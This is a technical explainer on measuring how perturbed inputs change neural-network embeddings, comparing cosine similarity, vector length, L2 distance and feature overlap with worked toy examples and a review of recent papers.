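# Measuring how perturbed inputs change neural embeddings: cosine similarity, vector length and feature-level measures

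## What an embedding is and how its change is measured

An encoder is a neural network, or part of one, that turns an input such as a sentence, a photograph or a recording into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, often several hundred or a few thousand in total. Later computations use only the embedding. For example, a search engine compares a query's embedding with those of stored documents, and a small classifier can assign a chest X-ray to a disease class from its embedding. Two well-known families of image encoder are CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million unlabelled images.

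Inputs in daily use are rarely clean, because people compress photographs, mistype queries and record speech in noisy rooms. These perturbations change the embedding, even where a person would say the content is the same. This change, with the encoder held fixed, is called drift. It is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the clean and the perturbed vector, but there are several other measures, and they can disagree. To see how, suppose a toy encoder with three coordinates gives a clean input the embedding (3, 4, 0).

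### From many vectors to one

Most encoders first produce many vectors per input. A language model produces one for each token (a word or part of one), a speech encoder one for each frame (a short slice of audio), and many image encoders one for each patch of the picture. Pooling combines these into a single vector. Mean pooling takes their average, e = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n. Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, apply it to the language model BERT, skipping the padding that fills short sentences up to a common length. Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *Quieter Than the Room*, average over the frames of a recording. Last-token pooling keeps only the final vector. Max pooling takes the largest value in each coordinate. As *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains, max pooling strengthens signals that only a few tokens carry, which averaging dilutes, but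 it is more sensitive to outliers.

Suppose the toy input has two tokens, with vectors (2, 6, 0) and (4, 2, 0). Mean pooling gives (3, 4, 0), max pooling gives (4, 6, 0) and last-token pooling gives (4, 2, 0). If a typing error changes the first token's vector to (2, 6, 2) and leaves the second unchanged, the mean becomes (3, 4, 1) and the maximum becomes (4, 6, 2), but the last-token embedding stays the same.

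Real encoders mix information across positions, so an edit in one place usually affects the others to some degree. Kovalev and Manocha tested this in speech encoders by adding sound only in the pauses of a recording, then averaging only the speech frames whose own stretch of input contained none of the added sound. This restricted average still drifted 0.28 times as much as the full average (median ratio).

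No pooling rule is best everywhere. For a document-search model built on Gemma 3, which reads text from left to right, *M3DR* (2025) reports a retrieval score of 49.3 with the last token and 35.9 with the mean. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) found that mean pooling scored higher on a text-embedding model than the alternatives, including a pooler with learned attention weights. The last token is not always best in left-to-right models, even though only that token has access to the whole input. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on three such models and found the last token significantly worse than the best rule, a hierarchical scheme over windows of tokens. On concepts of moderate difficulty, the gap was 0.042 to 0.113 in AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a passage with the concept above one without it. A likely reason the results differ is that training a model for retrieval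 through its last token teaches it to put a summary there, which training only on next-word prediction encourages less.

The choice of layer also affects both how well an embedding performs and how much drift is measured. An encoder computes its vectors in a stack of layers, and researchers can read them from any layer. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer of several language models on 32 embedding tasks. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average. Kovalev and Manocha measured drift in a set of spoken commands with white noise added. At the last layer, they found that noise in the pauses caused 2.4 times as much drift as noise in the speech. The ratio was 1.7 when they used the weighted sum of layers that the task classifier used.

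Even within one layer, the position at which an embedding is read matters. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) printed short directives such as "Answer is B" on images and read the embeddings of a small vision-language model, which answers questions about images, at five positions in its final layer. At the last token before the answer, the average cosine similarity to the clean embedding was 0.866 when the question was open and 0.918 when the prompt listed the options. A drift figure is therefore hard to compare with others unless its layer, position and pooling rule are reported.

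### Which perturbations should leave the meaning intact

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write a perturbation as a function P(x, k), where x is the input and k is a parameter that sets the strength, such as the quality factor in JPEG compression. Their nine perturbations include changes in brightness and contrast, several kinds of blur, and random noise. They chose ranges of k that occur in ordinary image editing. Adversarial perturbations are different because an attacker designs them to cause the worst possible error.

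For text, Heydari and colleagues replace content words with synonyms, delete them or mask them, and the strength is the share of content words they alter. They concede that high strengths may change the meaning, so their scores measure the embedding's stability and do not guarantee that the two sentences are equivalent. Even low strengths can change the meaning, because adverbs count as content words and deleting "never" reverses a sentence. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more cautious in most of their changes. They keep the request, alter what surrounds it with an irrelevant sentence or a formatting wrapper, and compare the model's activity at the same place in the preserved text.

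Whether a change is harmless depends on the question the embedding is used to answer. Wani and colleagues shift images by up to 16 pixels and rotate them by 30 degrees, and a person can still easily recognise the content. But they acknowledge that rotation can change the correct answer to a question about which object is to the left of another. As a check, they tried blur and compression, which cannot move objects. These flipped the model's answers at similar rates, 8.0% for Gaussian blur and 7.4% for JPEG compression, in a small test on 100 images. The printed directives are harder to judge because they leave the scene intact but add an instruction to the image. Wani and colleagues themselves classify this as prompt injection, the smuggling of instructions into a model's input. A large drift in the embedding may then be a correct response to new content.

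### The other meaning of drift

Researchers also use "drift" for a change in the encoder. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) gives the same inputs to two models, one trained on clean data and the other on noisy data, and uses cosine similarity to compare their internal vectors for each input. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) uses "drift" for the difference between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, for the effect of added Gaussian noise, and for the effect of quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision).

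How to interpret a cosine depends on whether the encoder or the input changed. Suppose that retraining swaps the toy encoder's first two coordinates for every input. The embedding (3, 4, 0) becomes (4, 3, 0), and its cosine with the old vector is 0.96. All distances among inputs stay the same, and a classifier trained on the new coordinates will do just as well. Studies of retraining therefore often add centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similar the relations among examples are in two sets of embeddings and is unaffected by such a swap. But if blurring a photograph moves its embedding from (3, 4, 0) to (4, 3, 0), the cosine is also 0.96, and the downstream classifier may give a wrong answer because it was trained on the old coordinates. From here on, drift means the change in an embedding when the input is perturbed and the encoder is fixed.

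### The measures and their formulas

Write e for the clean embedding and e′ for the perturbed one. The norm of a vector is its length,

‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_d²),

which for (3, 4, 0) is √(9 + 16) = 5. Any vector other than zero is its norm times a vector of length 1 that carries the direction, a decomposition that Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, use to alter one part without the other. In the toy case it is 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0).

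Cosine similarity compares the directions:

cos(e, e′) = (e · e′) / (‖e‖ ‖e′‖),

where e · e′ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The value is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Cosine distance is one minus this value. The division removes length from the comparison. Kulkarni (2026), in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres*, multiplies one of two vectors by five and their cosine stays at 0.8. That is convenient when only the pattern matters and a loss when length carries information; Kulkarni's example is a weak and a strong response to a treatment, which may share a pattern. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), on encoders for chest X-rays, equates a cosine of 1 with a perturbation that "caused no change". This holds for direction only. The length may have changed by any factor.

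The norm ratio, ‖e′‖ / ‖e‖, records that factor. The L2 distance,

‖e′ − e‖ = √((e′₁ − e₁)² + … + (e′_d − e_d)²),

is the straight line between the tips of the two arrows and grows with changes of either kind. It depends on the encoder's scale, since a distance of 5 is large for a vector of norm 5 and slight for one of norm 500. Relative L2 change corrects for this by dividing by the clean norm: ‖e′ − e‖ / ‖e‖. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features*, use it under the name NRMSE, with a tiny constant added to the denominator. They prefer it to cosine similarity as a gauge of how strongly they have distorted an image's features, partly because rescaling can make the relative change large while the cosine stays at 1.

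Feature overlap ignores amounts and asks which coordinates are in use. If A is the set of active (nonzero) coordinates in the clean vector and A′ the set in the perturbed one,

overlap = |A ∩ A′| / |A ∪ A′|,

the number active in both divided by the number active in either. Ordinary embeddings have few exact zeros, so researchers usually count the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Mei and Ma also record how far each feature's activity rises or falls, which a bare count leaves out.

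These measures all compare two vectors, but they don't show how the change affects the readout, which is the computation that uses the embedding. In the simplest case, the readout is a linear score, w · e + b, with fixed weights w and offset b, and the decision changes when the score crosses a threshold. The margin is the distance between the score and that threshold. If the margin is small, even a small drift in the embedding can flip the decision. Drift perpendicular to w doesn't change the score, however large it is.

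To give drift a scale, researchers divide it by a reference distance D between naturally different inputs and report d(e, e′) / D. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) uses the average cosine distance between all pairs of different search queries as D. Kovalev and Manocha use the distance between repeated recordings of one speaker saying the same sentence, and Wani and colleagues use the distance between pairs of unrelated images. A ratio of 1 therefore indicates mild drift when D comes from repeated recordings, but not when it comes from unrelated images.

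### Three changes to one vector

Suppose three perturbations each change the embedding (3, 4, 0). The first doubles it to (6, 8, 0), the second rotates it to (4, 3, 0), and the third raises the last coordinate from 0 to 1, giving (3, 4, 1).

| Perturbed vector | Cosine similarity | Norm ratio | L2 distance | Relative L2 change | Feature overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (6, 8, 0) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
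| (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.28 | 1 |
| (3, 4, 1) | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1 | 0.20 | 2/3 |

The turn is the largest change by cosine similarity, while the doubling is no change. The doubling is by far the largest change by L2 distance, and the new coordinate is the smallest. Only the new coordinate changes the feature overlap, because it leaves the two vectors sharing two of three active coordinates. The turn and the doubling do not change which coordinates are active.

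Even with a reference distance for comparison, the two measures can disagree. Suppose an unrelated input has the embedding (0, 4, 3), which is at a cosine distance of 0.36 and an L2 distance of 4.24 from the clean vector. Doubling the clean vector moves it further than 4.24 by L2 distance, but gives a cosine distance of 0 because its direction is unchanged.

None of the measures is right for every readout, because each perturbation changes the decision of some readout that the other two leave unchanged. For example, a readout may decide by the sign of a score. The score e₁ − e₂ goes from −1 to 1 under the turn but stays negative under the other two perturbations. The score e₁ + e₂ − 10 becomes positive only under the doubling, and e₃ − 0.5 becomes positive only when the third coordinate appears.

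The two measures disagree in the same way on real embeddings. For the printed directives, Wani and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.866 and an L2 distance of 1,027 at the last token before a freely worded answer. When the embeddings are averaged over the answer's tokens, the figures are 0.820 and 484. Cosine similarity therefore shows more drift in the answer, while L2 distance shows more in the token before it, presumably because the vectors at the two points differ in length. Part of the drift in the answer also comes from changes in its wording. Because the measures can disagree, some studies report more than one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on encoders for geospatial data, uses cosine similarity, L2 distance and CKA.

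### Scoring robustness without labels

Drift is attractive as a test of robustness because it needs no labels. It requires only an encoder and images to perturb, whereas a test of accuracy also needs the correct answer for each image. Liu and colleagues computed their robustness scores without labels, then used labels to check whether the scores were related to accuracy. Accuracy on perturbed images fell roughly linearly as drift rose, and a line fitted on half of the data predicted accuracy on the other half with low error. Fitting that line requires labels once for a given encoder and task.

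Their result comes from embeddings that the encoder rescales to length 1, as many image encoders do, so the embeddings could not differ in length as the doubled vector does. If an encoder preserves lengths and a readout uses them, the doubling would flip the decision but leave cosine similarity at 1, which indicates perfect stability. A fall in accuracy would reveal the error if there were labels, but users who measure drift because they have no labels can't check this, so they have to choose a measure based on what the readout uses.

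## What the cosine formula registers and what it leaves out

An equation relates cosine similarity, L2 distance and the norms of the two vectors, and shows which part of a change each measure captures. It follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for every encoder.

### Splitting distance into length and turning

Multiplying out the squared L2 distance gives

‖e′ − e‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖e′‖² − 2 e · e′,

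and by the definition of cosine similarity, e · e′ equals ‖e‖ ‖e′‖ cos(e, e′). Substituting this, then subtracting and adding 2‖e‖‖e′‖, collects the norms into a square:

‖e′ − e‖² = (‖e′‖ − ‖e‖)² + 2 ‖e‖ ‖e′‖ (1 − cos(e, e′)).

The squared distance between two embeddings e and e′ is the sum of a length term, (‖e‖ − ‖e′‖)², and a turning term, 2‖e‖‖e′‖(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. Cosine distance is the factor 1 − cos θ in the turning term. It leaves out the length term and the weight 2‖e‖‖e′‖, which makes a given turn add more to the squared distance when the vectors are longer.

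Doubling the toy embedding (3, 4, 0) produces a squared distance of 25, all from the length term. Turning it to (4, 3, 0) produces a squared distance of 2, all from the turning term. Raising its third coordinate from 0 to 1 produces a squared distance of 1, with 0.99 from the turning term and 0.01 from the length term.

The weight also explains why Wani and colleagues found, for printed directives, that the last token before the answer had a higher cosine similarity than the averaged answer but also a larger L2 distance. If the norms did not change, and the averages are treated as if they came from one input, the identity implies a norm of about 1,980 at the last token and about 810 for the averaged answer.

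Dividing by ‖e‖² puts the identity in terms of the relative L2 change R and the norm ratio ρ:

R² = (ρ − 1)² + 2ρ (1 − cos(e, e′)).

L2 distance alone does not distinguish a rotation from a change in length. A relative change of 0.5 could mean that the vector grew by half, shrank by half, or kept its length and rotated by 29°. Vardhan and Teja compare the two kinds of damage fairly by matching their L2 distance. For a vector of length 20 and a displacement of 5, they would either multiply the vector by 1.25 or 0.75, or rotate it by about 14°.

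Cosine similarity and L2 distance together do not always show whether the perturbation lengthened or shortened the vector. With a cosine of 0.9 and an L2 distance equal to half the original vector's length, the ratio of the new norm to the original could be either 1.14 or 0.66. It is simpler to report the norm ratio itself.

Relative L2 change depends on both length and direction. D'Alberto (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant*, studies the compression of vectors that a language model stores while it generates text. The paper calls the squared relative L2 change "scale error" and cosine distance "direction error", and treats them as independent, so that a method could have perfect scale and poor direction. The identity rules this out, because the "scale error" is 0 only when the two vectors are identical. A 60° turn at constant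 length, for example, has a "scale error" of 1. The quantity (ρ − 1)² would measure only the change in length.

If both vectors have length 1, the squared L2 distance is exactly twice the cosine distance. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) proves this and notes that nearest-neighbour search then returns the same results with either measure. Reporting L2 distance beside cosine similarity therefore adds no information when the encoder normalises its embeddings.

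### Why small turns look negligible

Cosine similarity also has an uneven scale. For a small angle θ, in radians, the cosine distance is approximately θ²/2, so halving the angle quarters the distance. If an embedding e turns by θ without changing length, it moves a straight-line distance of 2‖e‖ sin(θ/2), which is nearly proportional to θ for small angles.

Rotations of 10° and 30° have cosines of 0.985 and 0.866. The 30° rotation has three times the straight-line distance of the 10° rotation and almost nine times the cosine distance. David, Fomin and LeVi give this example in *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typing errors affect classifiers that read a language model's internal vectors, as one of their reasons for reporting angles in degrees. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a displacement of 14% of the vector's length, although it looks like almost perfect stability.

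Cosine similarity can be converted to chordal distance, which *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) defines as √(2(1 − cos)), the straight-line distance between two vectors after both have been scaled to length 1. Chordal distance is more sensitive than cosine similarity to changes in angle near 0°. Near 180°, both measures change little with angle, and chordal distance changes only half as much as the cosine. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) recommends distances between normalised vectors as more sensitive than cosine similarity near both 0° and 180°, but this is correct only near 0°.

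Cosine and angle give the same ranking of individual inputs by how far their embeddings turn, since a larger angle always has a lower cosine. However, average cosine and average angle can compare encoders differently. Suppose one encoder turns every embedding by 20°, while another turns half of them by 28.4° and the rest not at all. Both have an average cosine of 0.94, but the average angle is 20° for the first and 14.2° for the second.

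Sums are distorted too, because cosine distance is not a metric. The distance from A to C can be greater than the distances from A to B and from B to C combined. Two successive 30° turns in the same plane have cosine distances of 0.134 each, but the combined 60° turn has a cosine distance of 0.5. Adding up cosine distances over a series of small perturbations can therefore understate the total change. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) proves that the angle itself satisfies the triangle inequality, so it does not have this problem.

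### Why large noise becomes hard to grade

At the other end of the scale, cosine similarity barely distinguishes large changes from very large ones. Suppose a perturbation adds a noise vector n at right angles to the embedding, with relative size r = ‖n‖ / ‖e‖. The dot product e · (e + n) is then just ‖e‖², and by Pythagoras the new norm is ‖e‖√(1 + r²). Hence

cos(e, e + n) = 1 / √(1 + r²).

Assuming the right angle is reasonable for random noise in a space with many dimensions. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives that the cosine between two vectors with independent, zero-mean coordinates is typically of the order of 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.04, so the angle is within a few degrees of a right angle.

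| Relative noise r | Cosine similarity | Angle | Norm ratio | Scale-invariant ratio (dB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 5.7° | 1.005 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 26.6° | 1.12 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 45.0° | 1.41 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.316 | 71.6° | 3.16 | −9.5 |
| 5 | 0.196 | 78.7° | 5.10 | −14.0 |

Doubling the noise from 0.5 to 1 times the length of the embedding lowers the cosine by 0.19, but doubling it from 5 to 10 times lowers it by only 0.10. Once the noise is several times as long as the embedding, the perturbed vector points mostly along the noise, and more noise brings the angle closer to 90° but never past it. Zhao and colleagues derive that the cosine's sensitivity to further noise falls as 1/r² for large r, where r is the length of the noise divided by the length of the embedding. Their measurements on image features follow a curve of the same shape. This loss of sensitivity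 is their other reason for using relative L2 change to match the strength of distortions.

The cosine is most sensitive to changes in r at r ≈ 0.7 and less sensitive at smaller and larger values. The norm ratio is only half a percent above 1 at r = 0.1, but at large r it grows almost in proportion to the noise. An unchanged norm is therefore weak evidence that little has happened, while a large increase can indicate additional noise at levels where the cosine barely changes. If the encoder normalises its output, this information is lost because every vector has length 1, and the L2 distance between two vectors less than 90° apart cannot exceed 1.41.

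Engineers who separate speech from background sound use a measure that does not flatten as cosine similarity does. *SDR* (2018) splits an output into a part along the target and a residual at right angles to it, and takes the ratio of their squared lengths in decibels. For the embeddings in the noise example, this ratio is 20 log₁₀(1/r), so each tenfold increase in noise lowers it by 20 dB at any level (last column of the table). Like cosine similarity, the ratio depends only on the angle, so it does not register changes in length. The paper therefore proposes a second version that adds the error from rescaling, partly to penalise outputs that are too quiet.

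The orthogonal model describes noise added directly to the embedding. When the input is perturbed instead, the change passes through the encoder and may have a systematic part. For example, if blur halves an embedding's length and also adds orthogonal noise with r = 0.5 relative to the original length, the cosine is 0.71, compared with 0.89 without the shrinkage, because the same amount of noise rotates a shorter vector more.

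### How drift changes a linear score

None of these measures uses the weights of the readout. For a linear score w · e + b, a drift from e to e′ changes the score by

w · (e′ − e) = ‖w‖ ‖e′ − e‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the weights and the change in the embedding. At a right angle cos φ is 0, which is why perpendicular drift leaves the score alone.

A harmless change to an embedding can lower cosine similarity more than a change that flips a readout's decision. For example, a linear readout with unit-length weights w = (0.8, −0.6, 0) and offset b = 0.2 gives the embedding (3, 4, 0) a score of 0.2, and the decision flips if the score becomes negative. Adding 10 to the third coordinate gives (3, 4, 10), which has a cosine of only 0.45 with the original embedding, but the score remains 0.2. Moving the original embedding by 0.3 against the weights gives (2.76, 4.18, 0), which has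 a cosine of 0.998 with the original, but the score falls to −0.1 and the decision flips.

Kovalev and Manocha suggest that this argument may explain their speech results. Noise in the pauses often caused more drift than noise during speech, but it reduced task performance less. They did not measure how the drift aligned with the readout's weights and leave that test to future work.

Since cos φ cannot exceed 1 in size, the change in the score obeys a bound:

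|w · (e′ − e)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖e′ − e‖.

A decision therefore cannot change if the L2 distance is smaller than the margin divided by ‖w‖, which is 0.2 in the example. This bound is tight for a change along w but loose for random noise. In 768 dimensions, a random change typically has |cos φ| of about 1/28, so it moves the score by about 1/28 of what the bound allows.

Drift caused by real perturbations may not be random, so w · (e′ − e) is worth computing directly. This requires the readout and the two embeddings but no labels. Labels are needed only to decide whether the original or the changed prediction was correct.

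With several classes, the choice between classes i and j depends on the difference of their weight vectors, wᵢ − wⱼ. The differences among ten classes span at most nine dimensions. In a 768-dimensional embedding, that leaves at least 759 dimensions in which drift cannot change the predicted class, though it can bring the cosine close to zero. A nonlinear readout has no single w, but its gradient plays the same role for small changes.

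If the norm stays the same, cosine similarity also limits how much the score w · e can change. David and colleagues use the straight-line distance 2‖e‖ sin(θ/2) for this bound, after finding that typing errors barely changed the norms of their vectors. At a cosine of 0.99, the score can change by up to 14% of ‖w‖‖e‖. Without information about the norm, even a cosine of 1 gives no bound, because scaling the embedding by a large enough factor can change the score by any amount unless w · e is zero.

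### Where length matters and where it disappears

For a linear readout, multiplying the embedding by a positive factor α changes the score from w · e + b to α(w · e) + b. This can change the score's sign only if the offset b is nonzero. For example, doubling (3, 4, 0) raises the score e₁ + e₂ − 10 from −3 to 4. In a linear classifier without offsets, rescaling keeps the predicted class the same but changes the reported confidence. If two classes have scores of 2 and 1, softmax gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Doubling the embedding changes the scores to 4 and 2 and the probabilities to 88% and 12%.

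In dot-product search, rescaling a stored document can change its place in the ranking, but rescaling the query does not change the ranking. The score is the product of the two norms and the cosine, so rescaling the query multiplies every document's score by the same factor. One may therefore assume that the query has length 1, as *SOAR* (2024), a paper on fast search, observes. The query's norm does matter if a system returns only documents above a fixed score. Attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens, also uses dot products, and D'Alberto explains that an exponential function then amplifies errors in them.

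In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) recommends pairing every measure that ignores scale with one that is sensitive to it. The paper concerns compressed models, but its demonstration applies to any fixed readout. Varshney constructed artificial scores and shifted them all by a constant. The shift preserved the order of the scores, so AUROC did not change, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550. Varshney also tested a different fault, a signal weakened relative to the noise. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal. To tell the two faults apart, Varshney suggests regressing the new scores on the old ones.

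Other systems discard vector length before the readout. CLIP scales its embeddings to length 1 in both training and use, and Bouhsine argues that cosine similarity is well suited to encoders trained this way. For these encoders, a measure of drift that includes the norm before scaling would count changes that never reach the readout.

Layer normalisation, a standard step inside transformers, has a similar effect. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes it as removing the component along the uniform vector (1, 1, …, 1), scaling the remainder to length 1 and multiplying it by √d, where d is the number of dimensions. A learned scale and shift follow. RMSNorm, a common variant, does not remove the uniform component. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that RMSNorm's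 outputs lie on an ellipsoid fixed by the learned weights, whatever the length of the input.

Because layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, cosine similarity can also register a change that layer normalisation discards. Adding 5 to every coordinate of (3, 4, 0) gives (8, 9, 5), which has a cosine of 0.92 with the original, but layer normalisation gives both vectors the same output. This may seldom matter in language models. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and found that the internal vectors had, on average, almost no component along the uniform vector, whose coordinates are all equal. They did not test whether perturbations introduce such a component.

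Vector length still has some effect in a network that normalises internally. In many transformers, each layer normalises a copy of a running vector, computes an update from that copy and adds the update to the original. Suppose the running vector is (3, 4, 0) and the update is (0, 0, 5). Doubling the running vector does not change the normalised copy, so the update is the same, but the sum is now (6, 8, 5) instead of (3, 4, 5). The cosine between these sums is 0.95. A change in length alone in one layer has become a change in direction in the next, and normalising at the end will not undo it. This is consistent with Vardhan and Teja's finding that rescaling the vectors in a model's middle layers still harmed its performance.

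### Should a measure ignore the sign as well?

Cosine similarity treats an embedding and any positive multiple of it as the same. Tozzi (2026), in *Fubini-Study geometry of representation drift in high-dimensional data*, proposes to treat negative multiples as the same too. The Fubini–Study distance, which comes from projective geometry, is for real vectors

d_FS(e, e′) = arccos |cos(e, e′)|.

It measures the angle between the lines on which the two vectors lie, so a vector and its exact opposite are at distance 0. The value ranges from 0° to 90°.

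Tozzi argues that the usual measures overstate change when a representation has no natural sign or scale, because they count arbitrary choices of sign or scale as changes in the data. To test this, Tozzi slides a window over a dataset of 1,797 small images of handwritten digits. For each of 32 windows, he computes the first principal component, which is the direction in which the images in that window vary most. This direction has no natural sign, since v and −v describe the same line. Summed over all steps, the ordinary angle came to 51.15 radians and the Fubini–Study distance, which ignores sign, came to 14.72. The sign flipped at 17 steps, and these flips accounted for the entire difference.

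The example shows that sign flips can dominate a measure of drift, but Tozzi overstates two details. The difference of 36.43 radians is 2.14 per flip, which implies that the lines also turned by about 29° on average at those steps. The paper instead says that each flip adds nearly π radians to the ordinary angle and nothing to the Fubini–Study distance. Where no flips occur, the Euclidean total cannot grow faster than the Fubini–Study total, because principal components are vectors of length 1 and the straight line between two of them is never longer than the angle in radians. The paper reports that it does grow faster there, and attributes this to effects of scale.

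*When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026) proves that the sign-blind angle satisfies the triangle inequality and equals the ordinary angle whenever the cosine is not negative. Mild perturbations usually leave the cosine well above zero, so using the sign-blind angle instead of the ordinary one rarely changes measurements of drift in an encoder.

Where the signed and sign-blind versions disagree, the sign-blind one is usually the wrong choice. If a perturbation turned (3, 4, 0) into (−3, −4, 0), the Fubini–Study distance would be 0, but every linear score w · e without an offset would change sign. The same fixed weights produced both vectors, so the reversal is a response to the input, not an arbitrary convention. An exception would be a readout that uses only the square of w · e, which is the same for a vector and its opposite.

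Tozzi presents the distance as a refinement for representations defined only up to such equivalences, and suggests embeddings from independent training runs as one application. Those runs produce different encoders, whose embeddings can differ by rotations. Tozzi did not test rotations, and ignoring the sign does not remove them. When the encoder is fixed, the ordinary angle already has the useful properties: it is unaffected by positive rescaling, satisfies the triangle inequality and is largest when a vector is reversed.

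## Why the same cosine value can mean different things in different encoders

The angle between two embeddings depends on how the encoder scales its coordinates. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Dividing the first coordinate by 10 gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. If training does not determine these scales, two encoders can make identical predictions and still give different cosines for the same pair of inputs.

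### Rescaling that leaves every prediction unchanged

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove that this can happen in matrix factorisation, a simple kind of recommender model. Let X be a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, recording what each user consumed. The model learns matrices A and B such that XABᵀ approximates X. Each row of XA is a user's embedding, each row of B is an item's embedding, and the dot product of the two is the predicted score. Now choose any diagonal matrix D with positive entries, and replace A with AD and B with BD⁻¹. The predictions stay the same because

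(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = A D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ.

The cosine between items with embeddings bᵢ and bⱼ, however, becomes

bᵢ D⁻² bⱼᵀ / (‖bᵢD⁻¹‖ ‖bⱼD⁻¹‖),

which depends on D. For example, a user with embedding (0.1, 2) gives the items (10, 1) and (10, −1) scores of 3 and −1. With 10 and 1 on the diagonal of D, the user becomes (1, 2) and the items become (1, 1) and (1, −1). The scores are still 3 and −1, but the cosine between the items has dropped from 0.98 to 0.

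Whether training leaves D free depends on the penalty that keeps the learned numbers small. Steck and colleagues compare two objectives:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

If the penalty applies to the product ABᵀ, D cancels everywhere, so every scaling gives the same training loss. If it applies to XA and B separately, rescaling changes the penalty, and the solution is unique except for rotations, which preserve cosines. Steck and colleagues note that even unique cosines may be poor measures of similarity. The ambiguous objective matters in practice because it is equivalent to training with random dropout of inputs, which often predicts held-out data better.

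In the extreme case, where the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. Other choices give quite different cosines but leave the predictions unchanged. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Three reasonable scalings of 50-dimensional embeddings produced visibly different patterns of similarity.

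Bouhsine accepts this algebra but blames the training objective rather than cosine similarity. If training requires every item embedding to have length 1, a rescaling that changes those lengths is not allowed. Normalising after training does not prevent the problem, because training has already fixed some D. Bouhsine concedes that the problem is real for recommenders trained on dot products, for any embeddings normalised only after training, and for deep networks in which several training techniques implicitly set the scale of each layer.

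Bouhsine's proof that the constraint rules out every D has a gap, because stretching one coordinate can offset shrinking another. The items (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying their first coordinate by 1.22 and their second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but a cosine of 0.5. Such cases need a special arrangement of items, and adding the item (1, 0) would break this one. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (Zhao and Li, 2026) gives a firmer result for models such as CLIP that normalise the outputs of both encoders. It shows that the only remaining freedom is to rotate both sets of embeddings together. Cosines are therefore well defined, but individual coordinates are not, since a rotation mixes them.

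### From pairs of items to the drift of one input

Steck and colleagues discuss the similarity between different items, but their argument also applies to drift. Their model computes a user's embedding from the items the user has consumed, so adding an item to that history perturbs the input, and the cosine between the old and new embeddings depends on D.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) extends the argument to hidden layers and to any invertible matrix D. If a layer outputs Dh instead of h, and the next layer uses the weights WD⁻¹ instead of W, the result is still Wh. Cain made this change in a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. With a D that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, the predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between images changed by 0.08 on average and 37% of images got a new nearest neighbour.

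Cain compared different images, but the same algebra can also change which of two perturbations to one input appears to cause more drift. Suppose a clean embedding is (10, 1), a typing error changes it to (10, −1), and a deleted word changes it to (2, 1). The cosines are 0.98 for the typing error and 0.93 for the deletion, so the deletion appears to cause more drift. Dividing the first coordinate by 10 in every embedding changes the cosines to 0 and 0.83, which reverses the order. Multiplying the readout's first weight by 10 compensates for the division, so the change in a linear score, w · (e′ − e), is the same in both versions.

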